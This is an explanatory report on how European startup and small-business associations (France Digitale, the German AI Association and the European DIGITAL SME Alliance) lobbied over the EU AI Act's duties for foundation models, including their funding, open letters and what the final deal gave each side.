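# European startup and small-business associations on the EU AI Act: France Digitale, the German AI Association and the European DIGITAL SME Alliance

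## The associations, their members and the law they lobbied on

The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. Several trade associations lobbied in the name of Europe's startups and small technology firms, both during the negotiations and when the law was due to be applied. The main ones covered here are France Digitale in Paris, the German AI Association (KI Bundesverband) in Berlin and the European DIGITAL SME Alliance in Brussels (an SME is a small or medium-sized enterprise). The three wanted many of the same things, such as less paperwork for small firms, but disagreed about whether the companies that build the largest AI models should have legal duties of their own. Much of that disagreement stems from differences in their membership.

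### The law

The Act distinguishes models from systems. A model is the trained core, such as a large language model, and can serve many purposes in many products. A system is a finished product or service that uses a model for some purpose. Suppose a startup rents a language model from OpenAI and uses it to build a program that ranks job applicants. OpenAI is the provider of the model, because it developed the model and sells it under its own name. The startup is the provider of the system, and an employer that buys and uses the program is the deployer. People in this debate also call the startup a downstream firm, because it builds on another company's model.

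Lobbyists used these terms more loosely. In a statement of 30 November 2023, the German AI Association (2023) applied "deployers" to firms that adapt someone else's model for high-risk purposes. Many of these firms would count as providers of systems under the final text. The association also complained that the negotiators had no settled meaning for "models" and "systems", or for "developers" and "providers". It used "foundation model", the usual term in 2023, for what the Act now calls a general-purpose AI model.

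The Act's heavier duties apply to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is intended for a sensitive area listed in the Act, such as hiring, education, credit scoring or policing, or because it is part of a product, such as a medical device, that already needs an outside safety check under EU law. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, control the quality of the data, write technical documentation, allow for human oversight and make sure the system is accurate and robust. The deployer has fewer duties, which include following the provider's instructions, putting a competent person in charge of oversight and keeping the logs.

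General-purpose models have a chapter to themselves. Since 2 August 2025, the provider of any new model of this kind has had to:

- keep technical documentation ready for the authorities;
- tell downstream firms what the model can and cannot do;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content used in training.

Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk if training took more than 10^25 computing operations, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. Above the threshold, the provider must also notify the Commission, test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against attack. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine model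 providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission's proposal of 21 April 2021 dealt with systems and their uses and contained none of that chapter. The Council, which represents the governments of the member states, added provisions on general-purpose AI in its position of 6 December 2022, a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The European Parliament went further on 14 June 2023 and voted for duties on every developer of a foundation model. Executives of large European companies attacked that text in an open letter two weeks later. The final negotiation between the three institutions, known as the trilogue, nearly failed over this point in November, when France, Germany and Italy proposed "mandatory self-regulation", meaning codes of conduct instead of legal duties. The deal of 8 December 2023 kept legal duties for all general-purpose models and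 reserved the heaviest duties for the largest models. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and most high-risk duties were due two years later. The Commission proposed moving that date in its Digital Omnibus on AI of November 2025.

### Three memberships

France Digitale, founded in 2012, brings together young technology companies and the venture-capital funds that invest in them. Its co-chairs are a startup founder, Frédéric Mazzella of the car-sharing company BlaBlaCar, and an investor, Benoist Grossmann, who heads Eurazeo Investment Manager. In October 2025 France Digitale (2025) reported having 1,800 startups and 200 funds as members. In April 2026 its director general, Maya Noël, said it had more than 2,000 member companies, all headquartered in France or elsewhere in Europe. The association lobbies for these companies and introduces them to investors and to large corporations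 that might become customers.

The German AI Association is younger, founded in 2018, and works only on AI. It claimed more than 400 members in November 2023 and more than 450 companies a year later (KI Bundesverband, 2024). By June 2026, it claimed "over 650 companies" in a press release (KI Bundesverband, *Nach Satzungsreform*, 2026). That slightly overstated the number, since its entry in the German parliament's lobby register lists 635 members at the end of May 2026, of which 569 were organisations and 66 were individuals (Lobbyregister, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2026). Rasmus Rothe, founder of the Berlin AI firm Merantix, chairs the board, and Daniel Abbou manages the association.

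The German AI Association belongs to the European AI Forum, an umbrella for national AI associations. The German Startups Association (Startup-Verband) is a separate body that represents startups of every kind, and AI is one of many subjects it covers.

The European DIGITAL SME Alliance is a federation, and its reach is harder to measure. By its own account, it joins 30 national and regional associations and represents more than 45,000 information-technology firms, most of which belong through an association in their own country. Its profile on an EU website, the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *European DIGITAL SME Alliance*, gives the same number of associations but only around 20,000 firms. The profile may be older. Both figures describe the size of the network and don't show how many firms have approved a position on AI models.

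The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *About us* lists its memberships, which include SMEunited, the general European small-business lobby, and the Coalition for App Fairness, a campaign against the terms of Apple's and Google's app stores whose founders included Spotify and Epic Games. The Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence* describes its work on the AI Act as a campaign both for lower compliance costs and for "the strict regulation of AI foundation models". What its members sell explains why it wants both.

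### Firms that make models and firms that use them

On 16 April 2026, Noël testified under oath before a French parliamentary inquiry into digital dependence (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 29*, 2026). Asked how many of her members were in difficulty, she replied that France Digitale has two types of member: producers of technology, such as the cloud company OVH, and consumers of technology, such as the medical-appointments service Doctolib, which use existing technology to offer a service. She placed Mistral, the French developer of language models, among the producers.

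The consumers depend heavily on American suppliers. More than 70% of members call themselves dependent on American products, Noël told the inquiry, citing the association's annual survey. Members assess themselves and the question covers all technology, so the survey does not show that 70% build on an American AI model. Noël named cloud computing and office software as the main dependencies, with AI a growing third. Still, probably few of the 1,800 members train large models from scratch. That takes enormous amounts of computing power, and France Digitale reported in 2025 that only 11% of French AI startups call access to computing power a challenge, fewer than name recruitment or data.

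The German AI Association's members also include both developers and users of foundation models, and it tried to speak for both. In a 2023 statement, it wrote of the worries of "our member FM developers" (FM for foundation model) and pointed out that the firms using such models are the majority and often small.

Their interests differ on whether the developer of a general-purpose model should bear duties under the law. The applicant-ranking startup, as provider of a high-risk system, must answer for the quality of the training data and the robustness of the result, but OpenAI holds the training data. In *General-Purpose AI fit for European small-scale innovators*, its appeal to lawmakers, the European DIGITAL SME Alliance went through the draft article by article and argued that a small firm that reaches a model through an online interface cannot see the source data, write the full documentation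 or vouch for the developer's risk management. Duties on the model's developer would relieve that firm, but they would be a cost for Mistral, which has far less money to meet them than its American competitors.

Investors are harder to classify, since a venture fund may hold shares in companies of both kinds. Noël said that funds need to sell their shares within about ten years, but that Europe has too few buyers with enough capital and American companies are the ones able to take over. She also condemned the free cloud credits that American providers use to attract startups as anti-competitive, but said it was hard to oppose them head-on from a position of dependence. When the inquiry's chair, Philippe Latombe, asked whether France Digitale had lobbied the finance ministry to soften a French limit on such credits, she said it had not.

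In at least one recent dispute over AI, Noël argued largely from the producers' side. A bill in the French Senate would have made AI companies prove that they had not used copyright-protected works. Noël objected that this is nearly impossible to prove and that a rule for France alone would drive developers elsewhere. She also asked why France should put public money into Mistral only to stop it developing there. The bill would also have applied to firms that use models, so both producers and users among the members had reason to oppose it. She did not reject paying authors, and suggested a levy on AI producers as one way to fund it.

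### Who pays the German association

The German lobby register gives some detail on one association's finances. In 2025 the association itself took in €180,001–190,000 in membership fees, less than €300 per member, and its entry shows no donations and no public grants above €10,000. The register requires associations to name anyone who pays more than €10,000 and more than a tenth of all fees, and this association names nobody.

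It also owns a non-profit company, the Akademie für Künstliche Intelligenz, which lobbies on its behalf and is funded differently. The academy's separate entry in the Lobbyregister, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), shows about €1.6 million in public grants for 2025. Nearly €1 million of that came from a federal programme for coal regions, to help build an AI campus. The KI Stiftung, a foundation in Heilbronn, gave another €180,001–190,000. The academy had 19 fee-paying members of its own, and the largest were REWE Digital (the technology arm of a supermarket group), the logistics company Kühne & Nagel and the farm-machinery maker Claas.

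These are large companies, and companies of that size were already paying the academy in 2023, the year of the decisive talks on the Act. The Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2024), in its June version, lists Kühne & Nagel and the broadcaster RTL as the biggest fee payers that year. The German AI Association announced only in June 2026 that it was opening to large enterprises for the first time, provided they have an AI department of at least ten full-time staff. The engine maker DEUTZ and the coffee retailer Tchibo were among the first to join. None of the companies named is an American technology group, but the rule on names would have allowed a company to pay the academy about €15,000 in 2025 without being listed, because total fees were €150,001–160,000.

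The public grants bear more directly on the argument about models. In 2022 the academy received €540,001–550,000 in federal money for its part in OpenGPT-X, a project to build large European language models, and €190,001–200,000 for a feasibility study of a computing centre to train such models in Germany. Both sums appear in an earlier version of the Lobbyregister entry, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2024), from February 2024. The academy's task in OpenGPT-X was networking and publicity among politicians and businesses. It received a further €270,001–280,000 in 2023. So while the association argued over the rules for foundation models, the state was paying its subsidiary to promote such models. This gave the association another interest in common with model producers, though it does not prove that the grants shaped its position, which its model-making members would have wanted anyway.

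The association and its academy each declared €70,001–80,000 of lobbying costs for 2025, which is small by Brussels standards. Two watchdog groups counted €151 million in declared EU lobbying spending by the digital industry that year, up from €113 million in 2023, Agence Europe reported in *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025).

### The charge of disguised lobbying

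Money on that scale raises the suspicion that some of those who speak for small firms really speak for large ones. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance made this accusation in its appeal on general-purpose AI. It wrote that Big Tech was trying to keep such AI out of the Act, and that lawmakers should remember that these companies use "shell organisations" to pass as representatives of startups and SMEs. The appeal is undated but very likely comes from the second half of 2022, because it refers to a letter that three members of the European Parliament had sent "in July" to the Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, and that letter is from 2022.

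The letter concerned the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, the EU's rules for online platforms, rather than the AI Act. Paul Tang, Christel Schaldemose and René Repasi, all social democrats, wrote it after the fight over those two laws. They alleged that large technology companies had paid for campaigns without disclosing it, through groups that "impersonate being official representatives" of SMEs and others, as quoted in Techzine's *Big tech ‘shadow lobbying’ under fire in European Parliament*. The article does not name any groups.

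In October 2022, the three named their targets in formal complaints to the EU's Transparency Register. *Big Tech and industry lobby groups accused in EU transparency complaints* (Lomas, 2022), published by the news site TechCrunch, lists them as Amazon, Google and Meta; two industry associations, CCIA and IAB Europe; and three groups whose names suggest small business, Allied for Startups, SME Connect and the Connected Commerce Council. The complaints alleged, among other things, that the two industry associations had approached lawmakers on behalf of a campaign called Targeting Startups, which was not in the register. Tang called this "foul play", as Techzine reported in *EU lawmakers accuse US big tech of shadow lobbying*.

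Most of the accused replied, and all who did denied wrongdoing. Google said it had openly declared its partnership with the Connected Commerce Council. Amazon said it had never asked that group to lobby in Europe. The Council said the register had already looked into its entry and closed the case in June. CCIA said it had only signed a few joint statements. Allied for Startups described itself as an alliance of more than 40 independent startup associations that vote on its priorities each year. SME Connect conceded the most, explaining that large companies can join a circle called Friends of SMEs. Amazon, Google and Meta belong to it, according to *Innovation or irrelevance* by SOMO, a Dutch research group that studies multinationals. Three years later, after a complaint by two watchdogs, the register made Allied for Startups correct its declared lobbying budget. One of the watchdogs, LobbyControl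 (2025), calls Allied for Startups a Big Tech front group.

The evidence is fairly good that some groups with "startup" or "SME" in their names had undeclared or only partly declared ties to the largest platforms in 2022. France Digitale, the German AI Association and the European DIGITAL SME Alliance were not among those accused. On the AI Act, the Alliance warned of such ties only by analogy and named no group. It also had something to gain, because doubt about rival groups strengthens its own claim to speak for small firms. It has continued to raise the issue since, asserting in *Uncovering Big Tech Lobbying* that over 20% of participants in Commission workshops on technology rules did not disclose their industry ties. A startup association can oppose duties on large models without a hidden funder, if enough of its members build such models or its investors have put money into them.

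## The open letters of 2022 and 2023

### The associations' own letters

The European DIGITAL SME Alliance was the first of these groups to organise an open letter on the Act, very probably in September 2022. The letter addressed members of the European Parliament, and 60 companies and business associations signed it, according to the Alliance's *AI Act Open Letter Supporting AI Innovators*. The Alliance welcomed the planned law as "a great starting point", and none of the letter's seven demands would have removed any AI system from the law's scope.

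Most of the demands concerned help for small firms. The signatories wanted authorities to explain the law to companies without in-house lawyers, and regulatory sandboxes (schemes in which a firm tests an AI system under a regulator's supervision) to be mandatory. They wanted small firms to take part in writing the technical standards, and fines to match what such firms could afford. They also asked for investment in European digital infrastructure and for an AI Board that would monitor innovation as well as compliance.

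According to the European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Future Technologies & Artificial Intelligence*, the signatories complained that some changes to the draft reflected "an effort to push responsibility" from large developers onto smaller providers and users. They asked for "fair & balanced" obligations, a demand vague enough that a company could sign it without wanting strict rules for language models. In its separate appeal on general-purpose AI, the Alliance took the phrase to mean such rules.

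On 13 March 2023, three and a half months after the release of ChatGPT, a wider group of startup and AI associations issued a joint statement. The contacts were two France Digitale employees, Agata Hidalgo and Thomas Barreau. Some twenty associations backed it, including Tech Barcelona, according to Novobrief's *Tech Barcelona adheres to joint manifesto calling for pragmatic approach* (2023). The text, which the Spanish digital-industry association Adigital also published as *European startup and AI associations call for an AI Act* (2023), makes four demands:

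- An AI system should count as high-risk only if both the sector and the specific use are high-risk. In the courts, for instance, a search engine that finds past rulings for lawyers is much less risky than an assistant that suggests prison sentences to a judge.
- Sandboxes should be permanent, suit startups and be run by authorities that know the technology and the market. A firm that passes the tests should enjoy a presumption that it complies with the Act.
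- A new AI Office should have an advisory forum of business, academia and civil society, and should have to discuss the forum's opinions.
- Lawmakers should avoid writing provisions for every new application that attracts public attention.

The associations used ChatGPT as their example for the last demand. They argued that the Commission's proposal already contained obligations for generative AI, so lawmakers should build on those instead of creating new ones. This was only partly right. The 2021 proposal would have required firms to tell people when they were dealing with a chatbot or looking at a deepfake, but it placed no duties on companies for developing the underlying model. If lawmakers had followed the advice literally, OpenAI and any European rival would have had no duties as model developers.

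Parliament did not follow it, but moved towards the associations on other points. Its text of 14 June provided for an AI Office and an advisory forum, and would have reduced small firms' fees for outside conformity checks in proportion to their size and market share.

Six days after that vote, 24 organisations published a follow-up. France Digitale's *For an AI Act promoting responsible AI Innovation in Europe* (2023) presents it as a joint effort with European startup and AI associations, and Startup Poland (2023) printed the full text with the signatories. The signatories included France Digitale, the German Startups Association, the Internet Economy Foundation, the Italian AI association and startup groups from Austria to Sweden. Allied for Startups, one of the groups in the transparency complaints of 2022, also signed, but the German AI Association and the European DIGITAL SME Alliance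 did not.

The organisations took a friendly tone, welcoming "the progress made" on startups and small firms before raising practical complaints. They said that duties to keep documents might conflict with the EU's data-protection law, which requires firms to hold as little personal data as possible, and that assessments of a system's effect on fundamental rights might require estimates that a startup cannot produce. They wanted duties proportionate to company size, free sandboxes for small firms, a better-funded AI Board and regular checks on whether the Act was hurting European competitiveness.

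The 24 organisations made no demand about foundation models, although Parliament had just voted for duties on every developer of these models. Perhaps the organisations could not agree on the subject. One of them, Allied for Startups, warned against "overregulating the use of foundation models" in a separate open letter.

### The executives' letter of 30 June 2023

Ten days later, a group of mostly company heads, founders and investors sent Brussels a much harsher letter. Mukherjee (2023) reported for Reuters that its organisers were Cédric O, a former French digital minister; Jeannette zu Fürstenberg, founding partner of the venture-capital firm La Famiglia; and René Obermann, the chairman of Airbus. O told Reuters that they mainly objected to Parliament's version of the Act, because Parliament had moved from a "risk-based approach to a technology-based approach".

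O, one of the organisers, had a stake in the outcome. In April 2023 he had become a co-founder and shareholder of Mistral, which was building the models in question, through his consulting company, and he advised it on public affairs until February 2024. Philippe Latombe, who chairs the French inquiry into digital dependence, gave these dates when O testified on 13 May 2026, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 45* (2026). O did not dispute them and said under oath that he had co-founded the company. The signature list describes him only as a former secretary of state and does not mention his shares in Mistral.

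When the inquiry's rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, raised his change of role, O replied that his positions had not changed "one iota" since his time in government. He also said the provisions he had publicly criticised had entered the text only in September 2023. His own letter had attacked duties on models in general in June, so this cannot be true of those duties. He may have been thinking of the later idea of basing duties on the computing power used in training, which he criticised at length in the same hearing.

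*Artificial Intelligence: Europe's chance to rejoin the technological avant-garde* argued that Parliament's text would regulate foundation models heavily "regardless of their use cases", so companies that develop or implement them would face disproportionate compliance costs and liability risks. It predicted that highly innovative firms would then move abroad and investors would withdraw their capital from European foundation models and from European AI in general, leading to a "critical productivity gap" with the United States. The signatories thought the stakes were unusually high because they expected language models to replace search engines and become everyday assistants, and so to shape European culture as well as the economy.

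The claim about Parliament's text describes the law, but the others are predictions. The signatories gave no cost figures and named no company that planned to leave. The nearest case was an American company, OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, had threatened in May to withdraw ChatGPT from Europe but later said the company had no such plans.

They proposed instead that the law state only "broad principles in a risk-based approach". A dedicated EU body of experts, in dialogue with business, would apply these principles and adapt them as the technology developed and concrete risks appeared. Their reason was that little was yet known about generative AI's real risks or uses. They also wanted a transatlantic framework, so that American competitors would face binding rules too.

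The signatories accepted an "undeniable need for proper regulation" and asked for a regulator. They listed a duty of care in developing models, standard labels on AI-generated content and safety testing before release as "requirements that must be enforced". Krempl and Hahn wrote in *Business Leaders Sound the Alarm*, for the German technology site heise, that the signatories considered self-regulation by industry sufficient for this, but the letter contains no such sentence.

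Right after insisting on enforcement, the signatories called it "bureaucratic" to want to anchor the regulation of generative AI in law. They didn't explain how a regulator could punish a company for skipping safety tests if the law contained only principles. In November, France, Germany and Italy backed codes of conduct.

### Who signed

The letter's 163 signatories came from across industry, and startups were a large minority. By a rough count, a little over half hold posts in large or long-established companies, family firms, banks or investment funds, including Siemens, Renault, Carrefour, Deutsche Telekom and the food company Dr. Oetker. Fifty-two are listed as founders or co-founders, but a few of them, such as Ralph Dommermuth of United Internet and Yves Guillemot of the games company Ubisoft, run large companies. The rest are mainly managers of younger firms, heads of associations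 and academics.

Few of the companies were building large general-purpose models. Mistral was, and its three founding engineers, Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, all signed. Jean-Charles Samuelian-Werve signed as head of the health insurer Alan, but Fortune's *Mistral's secret powerbroker keeps Europe's AI hopes alive* (2025) describes him as also a co-founding adviser and board member of Mistral. Including O, at least five signatories had a role in Mistral, which was then very young. Yann LeCun signed as chief AI scientist of Meta, an American developer of large general-purpose models. Nobody signed for Aleph Alpha, then the best-known German developer of language models.

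The heads of several associations were on the list:

- Maya Noël of France Digitale;
- Daniel Abbou and Jörg Bienert, then chief executive and chairman of the German AI Association;
- Christian Miele, chairman of the German Startups Association;
- Clark Parsons of the Internet Economy Foundation.

Rasmus Rothe, now the German AI Association's chairman, signed on behalf of Merantix. Nobody signed on behalf of the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, and signing would have been hard to reconcile with its campaign for strict regulation of foundation models.

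The letter was consistent with the German AI Association's earlier position. On the day of Parliament's vote, the association had already accused lawmakers of "an unfounded and disproportionate fear of a new technology" (KI Bundesverband, 2023, in heise's translation). The letter was a bigger shift for France Digitale, the German Startups Association and the Internet Economy Foundation, which had all signed the friendly statement of 20 June that made no demand on foundation models. Their leaders signed the harsher letter under their own names and titles, which shows the leaders' views but not that the members had approved the text.

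Jim Hagemann Snabe, a signatory who chairs Siemens's supervisory board, has since become the Commission's AI envoy. *TI EU and civil society groups call on Commission* (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2026) reports that Transparency International EU and three other groups have asked the Commission to revoke his appointment over conflicts of interest.

### The replies, tested against Parliament's text

Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal who helped lead Parliament's work on the Act, answered the same day. "I am convinced they have not carefully read the text," he told Reuters, adding that the signatories had reacted to "a few who have a vested interest". He said their suggestions were already in the draft. He complained to other outlets that an "aggressive lobby of a few" had captured serious companies. He described the draft as a light regime with industry-led standards, and Krempl and Hahn quoted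 him as saying it required "transparency. Nothing else".

The Commission reacted angrily too, according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023). Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible, had already argued in a statement of 18 June 2023 that regulation gives startups "the legal certainty they need to innovate".

Tudorache was right to suspect a vested interest, given O's shares in Mistral, but he was wrong to say that the signatories had misread the text on their central point. Parliament's new Article 28b went well beyond transparency and placed duties on the developer of a foundation model whatever its customers used it for. According to PYMNTS's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models*, the developer would have to show, through design, testing and analysis, that it had identified and reduced reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, basic rights,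 the environment, democracy and the rule of law. It would also have duties on data quality, cybersecurity, energy use and registration in an EU database. The law firm Fieldfisher, in *The proposed regulation of AI foundation models and generative purpose AI*, called the documentation duties alone "extremely extensive".

The signatories were less accurate about who would carry the costs. They warned of burdens on companies "developing and implementing" the models, but Article 28b bound only the developers. Sidley's *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* (2023) explains that the article did not cover firms that only used a foundation model, though they could still have duties under other parts of the Act, such as those for high-risk systems. A startup building on OpenAI's model would even have benefited, because the article required the developer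 to provide technical documentation and instructions. Developers might have passed their costs on in higher prices, but the signatories did not make that argument. Nor did they explain the liability risks. The Act provides for fines, while a separate Commission proposal dealt with claims for damages.

Outside experts disagreed about the effect on small firms. Georg Ringe, a law professor in Hamburg, said in *Over 150 top execs fear Europe will create a 'critical productivity gap'* (Shin, 2023) that companies like Google have "an armada of lawyers" and that startups would suffer most. Francine Bennett of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, thought the absence of such rules was more likely to stifle innovation, because the full burden of compliance would fall on developers and deployers. Ringe's point applies most clearly to small companies that train their own foundation models,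 and Europe had few such companies in mid-2023.

Tudorache's other claim, that the draft already contained what the signatories wanted, is better supported. Parliament had adopted the draft by 499 votes to 28, and the official summary, the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, lists several matching provisions. Generative systems would have to disclose that their output was AI-generated. Six general principles, such as human oversight and technical robustness, would apply to all AI. Article 28b covered testing before release, and its duties to reduce risk come close to a duty of care. The details could come from technical standards, which industry helps to write. Under the European Parliament's amendments, if the standards bodies failed to deliver them, the Commission could issue its own specifications after consulting the AI Office and the advisory forum.

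The signatories wanted broad principles to replace the detailed duties that Parliament had set alongside its own principles. They also wanted a different kind of regulator. Parliament's AI Office would be independent and would advise national authorities, monitor how they applied the Act, mediate between them and coordinate joint investigations. The executives wanted a body that would itself turn broad principles into working requirements and revise those requirements as risks emerged, whereas Parliament's version would put the basic duties of a model developer in the law itself.

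## Whether duties should fall on the model or on its use

In the second half of 2023, the debate centred on Parliament's Article 28b. The associations had to decide whether to oppose, narrow or defend it, and their members disagreed.

### The German AI Association: uses first, with a short list for models

The German AI Association stated its opening position in *Towards the finish line*, a set of proposals from July 2023. It rejected both Parliament's approach and the Council's. The association argued that the Act classifies uses by risk, so lawmakers should not treat a model without an intended purpose as high-risk. It also objected that the Commission had estimated the costs of its own 2021 draft but not those of the model duties that Parliament and the Council added later. It predicted that American and Chinese companies would cope with any rules and even ask for more, because regulation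 keeps smaller rivals out.

It nevertheless proposed that model developers meet "reasonable" requirements on transparency and data, give the authorities documentation on request, publish disclaimers and document their cybersecurity tests. They would also have to show that a model behaves properly on critical issues, perhaps through standard tests that a certification authority would design and supervise. That last proposal goes further than anything the final Act requires of an ordinary model. The association disagreed with Parliament over the number and vagueness of the duties.

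Two members explained in the same paper how the rules would affect them. Jonas Andrulis, the founder of Aleph Alpha, called Article 28b "an inappropriate upstream shift of responsibility". He argued that a developer cannot reduce risks, judge bias in its data or prevent unlawful content without knowing what its customers will do with the model. Sina Youn wrote that her company, super.AI, which extracts information from documents and images, used GPT-4 for some of this work and could only hope that OpenAI would comply with the law on time. She asked whether super.AI could keep using the model if it suspected that OpenAI had not complied, and who would be liable. In the worst case, she wrote, the company would have to fall back on its own, weaker models.

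Youn feared a law that would make her company's position depend on another company's compliance. She did not ask for stricter rules on OpenAI, and the association printed her statement to support its case against Parliament. But her problem would remain if the developer had no duties, because super.AI would then have even less to rely on.

By 30 November the German AI Association had taken up this point. It still agreed with the French, German and Italian governments that the Act should regulate uses. It still opposed a special tier for models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, which it considered impractical and inflexible, and it wanted no new copyright duties. But it now asked for "a clearly specified and defined list of minimum requirements" for developers, including documentation for the firms that build on their models. It argued that without this documentation,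 those firms would face a liability risk they could not manage. It expected customers would then move to developers rich enough to promise to cover their legal costs, giving the largest companies still more of the market.

This is a good argument for some duties on developers, and it comes from an association that also represented Aleph Alpha. The other half of the demand is weaker, because the association wanted the list to apply to a "clearly specified" set of developers but rejected computation as the criterion for identifying them and suggested no other.

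### The European DIGITAL SME Alliance: regulate the dominant models

The European DIGITAL SME Alliance had argued since its earlier appeal that a small firm cannot document data it has never seen. It also argued that checking a model once, before it goes on sale, is cheaper than having every customer try to check it afterwards, because only a handful of companies can build the most advanced models, while hundreds may build products on them.

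For the last round of talks, the European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Tiered based regulation of AI foundation models to support SME innovation* proposed stricter rules than the German proposal did for the largest developers and more lenient ones for everyone else. Providers of very large models would have to pass a conformity assessment by an outside body, while models from startups and medium-sized firms would not be regulated. Borrowing from the Digital Markets Act, the Alliance suggested separating the two groups by computing power, number of end users and number of business users. It did not say whether a model would have to exceed a threshold on all three.

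Its president, Oliver Grün, said lawmakers should regulate models only "if they dominate the market". That test measures economic power, so it would cover a popular model that does little harm but not a dangerous one that few people use yet. It also fits poorly with the Alliance's own complaint. Like OpenAI's customers, a firm that builds on a small European developer's model cannot see the training data, and under this plan it would have no right to information about that data.

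Andrulis and the Alliance each had a point, because only the developer knows how it trained the model and only the downstream firm knows what the product is for. A law that puts every duty on one of them makes that firm answer for facts it doesn't have. This is why the German association, which had members on both sides, could support only the duty to pass documentation down the chain.

### The three governments' paper

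On 18 November 2023, France, Germany and Italy circulated a two-page paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*. They argued that the risks of AI lie in its applications. They opposed putting "un-tested norms" for foundation models into law and proposed "mandatory self-regulation" instead.

The mandatory part was a model card, a short document that every developer would have to publish. It would give details such as the model's number of parameters (the adjustable values inside it), its intended use, its known limits, and the results of bias studies and of attempts to make it misbehave. Codes of conduct would cover the rest. A new governance body could write guidelines and check the cards, and companies could report breaches to it. There would be no penalties at first, but the EU could create them after a further impact assessment if developers repeatedly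 broke the transparency rules and did not correct this. The governments also opposed a "two-tier approach", meaning heavier rules for the largest models.

Parliament wanted the law itself to set the rules. Three days earlier, Brando Benifei, who led its work with Tudorache, had said that leaving the matter to later decisions was "not the desired scenario", according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*.

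The German AI Association agreed with the governments that rules should apply to uses and have a single tier, but not that everything should be left to codes. It supported the spirit of a Commission compromise that gave developers legal obligations towards downstream firms. The DIGITAL SME Alliance welcomed self-regulation for small and medium-sized developers but rejected it for dominant ones, so it directly opposed the governments' single tier.

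France Digitale seems to have published no position of its own on foundation models that autumn. The March joint statement, which Adigital also published, and Maya Noël's signature on the executives' letter suggest that it favoured regulating uses. But both predate the governments' paper, so they do not show whether France Digitale supported self-regulation.

The clearest support for moves to limit the rules for foundation models to transparency came from the wider digital industry. On 23 November, 33 associations, including Bitkom in Germany and Numeum in France, signed *Let's give AI in Europe a fighting chance* (2023) by DIGITALEUROPE, a Brussels federation of technology companies and national trade associations. France Digitale, the German AI Association and the European DIGITAL SME Alliance did not sign it.

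### One hiring tool under five sets of rules

A firm of twelve people might rent a large American language model and use it to build a program that ranks job applicants. The table shows what each plan would require of the firm and of the company that supplies the model.

| Rules | American model developer | Twelve-person firm |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament's text, June 2023 | Tests the model, reduces foreseeable risks, documents and registers it, gives the firm instructions | Full high-risk duties for the hiring tool |
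| Three governments, November 2023 | Publishes a model card and follows a code; no penalties at first | Full high-risk duties |
| German AI Association | Meets a short list of minimum duties, including documentation for the firm | High-risk duties, if hiring stays on the list |
| European DIGITAL SME Alliance | Passes an outside assessment, if the model is dominant | High-risk duties, relying on that assessment for the model |
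| Final Act | Documents the model and informs the firm; tests for systemic risk if above the threshold | Full high-risk duties |

The firm's column hardly changes, because everyone accepted that the company selling a high-risk product must answer for it. The German association's plan could have changed it most, through a proposal unrelated to models. In July the association called the blanket treatment of employment tools as high-risk "excessive" and wanted to narrow the list to areas such as critical infrastructure and essential services. The firm might then have had no high-risk duties for its hiring tool.

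Suppose the tool ranks women below equally qualified men. The firm can discover this without seeing the training data by running pairs of CVs that differ only in the name. Finding out why is much harder. The cause may be the firm's own instructions to the model, which it can rewrite, or the model's training, which it cannot inspect or repair. Under Parliament's text, the developer would already have had to look for reasonably foreseeable risks of this kind. Under the governments' plan, the firm would have a model card and a body to complain to if the card proved false.

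The final Act falls in between. The firm learns what the model can and cannot do, but the fuller file on training, testing and evaluation, which *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) summarises, is for the authorities. If the model is above the systemic-risk threshold, as a leading American model very likely is, the developer must also test it for large-scale harms, but only the firm has to test it for ranking CVs.

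Each company can be fined for its own breaches. National law and other EU rules, rather than the Act, determine who compensates a rejected applicant. What the firm can recover from the developer depends largely on their contract, and a twelve-person firm has little power to negotiate the terms. The Act therefore did not resolve the German association's concern about liability.

### What the December deal gave each side

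The governments lost on their main points in the deal of 8 December 2023, which imposed legal duties and set two tiers. But the deal dropped most of the duties Parliament had wanted for ordinary models, including the general duty to find and reduce risks. The remaining requirements for those models looked much like a compulsory model card, enforced by fines.

The German AI Association got the short list and the documentation for downstream firms that it wanted. But the Act also included the computation threshold it had argued against and went further on copyright than it wanted. The association had been willing to accept copyright provisions "limited to demonstrating compliance with existing legislation". The duty to have a copyright policy roughly fits that description, but the public summary of training content was a new requirement.

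The European DIGITAL SME Alliance got the special tier it wanted for the largest models, but the Act leaves testing to the developer instead of requiring an outside assessment. The Alliance's two other measures were kept in a weaker form. The numbers of registered business users and end users are among the criteria, listed in an annex, for the Commission to consider when deciding whether to designate a model below the threshold. The Alliance didn't get its exemption for small developers, who have the same basic duties as other developers unless they release their models as free and open-source. That was probably better for downstream firms than the Alliance's own plan.

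The European DIGITAL SME Alliance welcomed the deal in *The EU agrees on rules to support the uptake of trustworthy AI*, saying that it reflected many of the Alliance's requests and that strict rules for very large models would give small firms legal certainty when building on them. Grün warned, however, that the EU was introducing a great many rules at once and might still prevent innovation. Others were unhappy with the same provisions. Allied for Startups published *Startups concerned about last-minute requirements on GPAI models agreed in AI trilogues* (2023), and in DIGITALEUROPE's *A milestone agreement, but at what cost* (2023) the federation's director complained that regulating foundation models had turned the risk-based approach "on its head".

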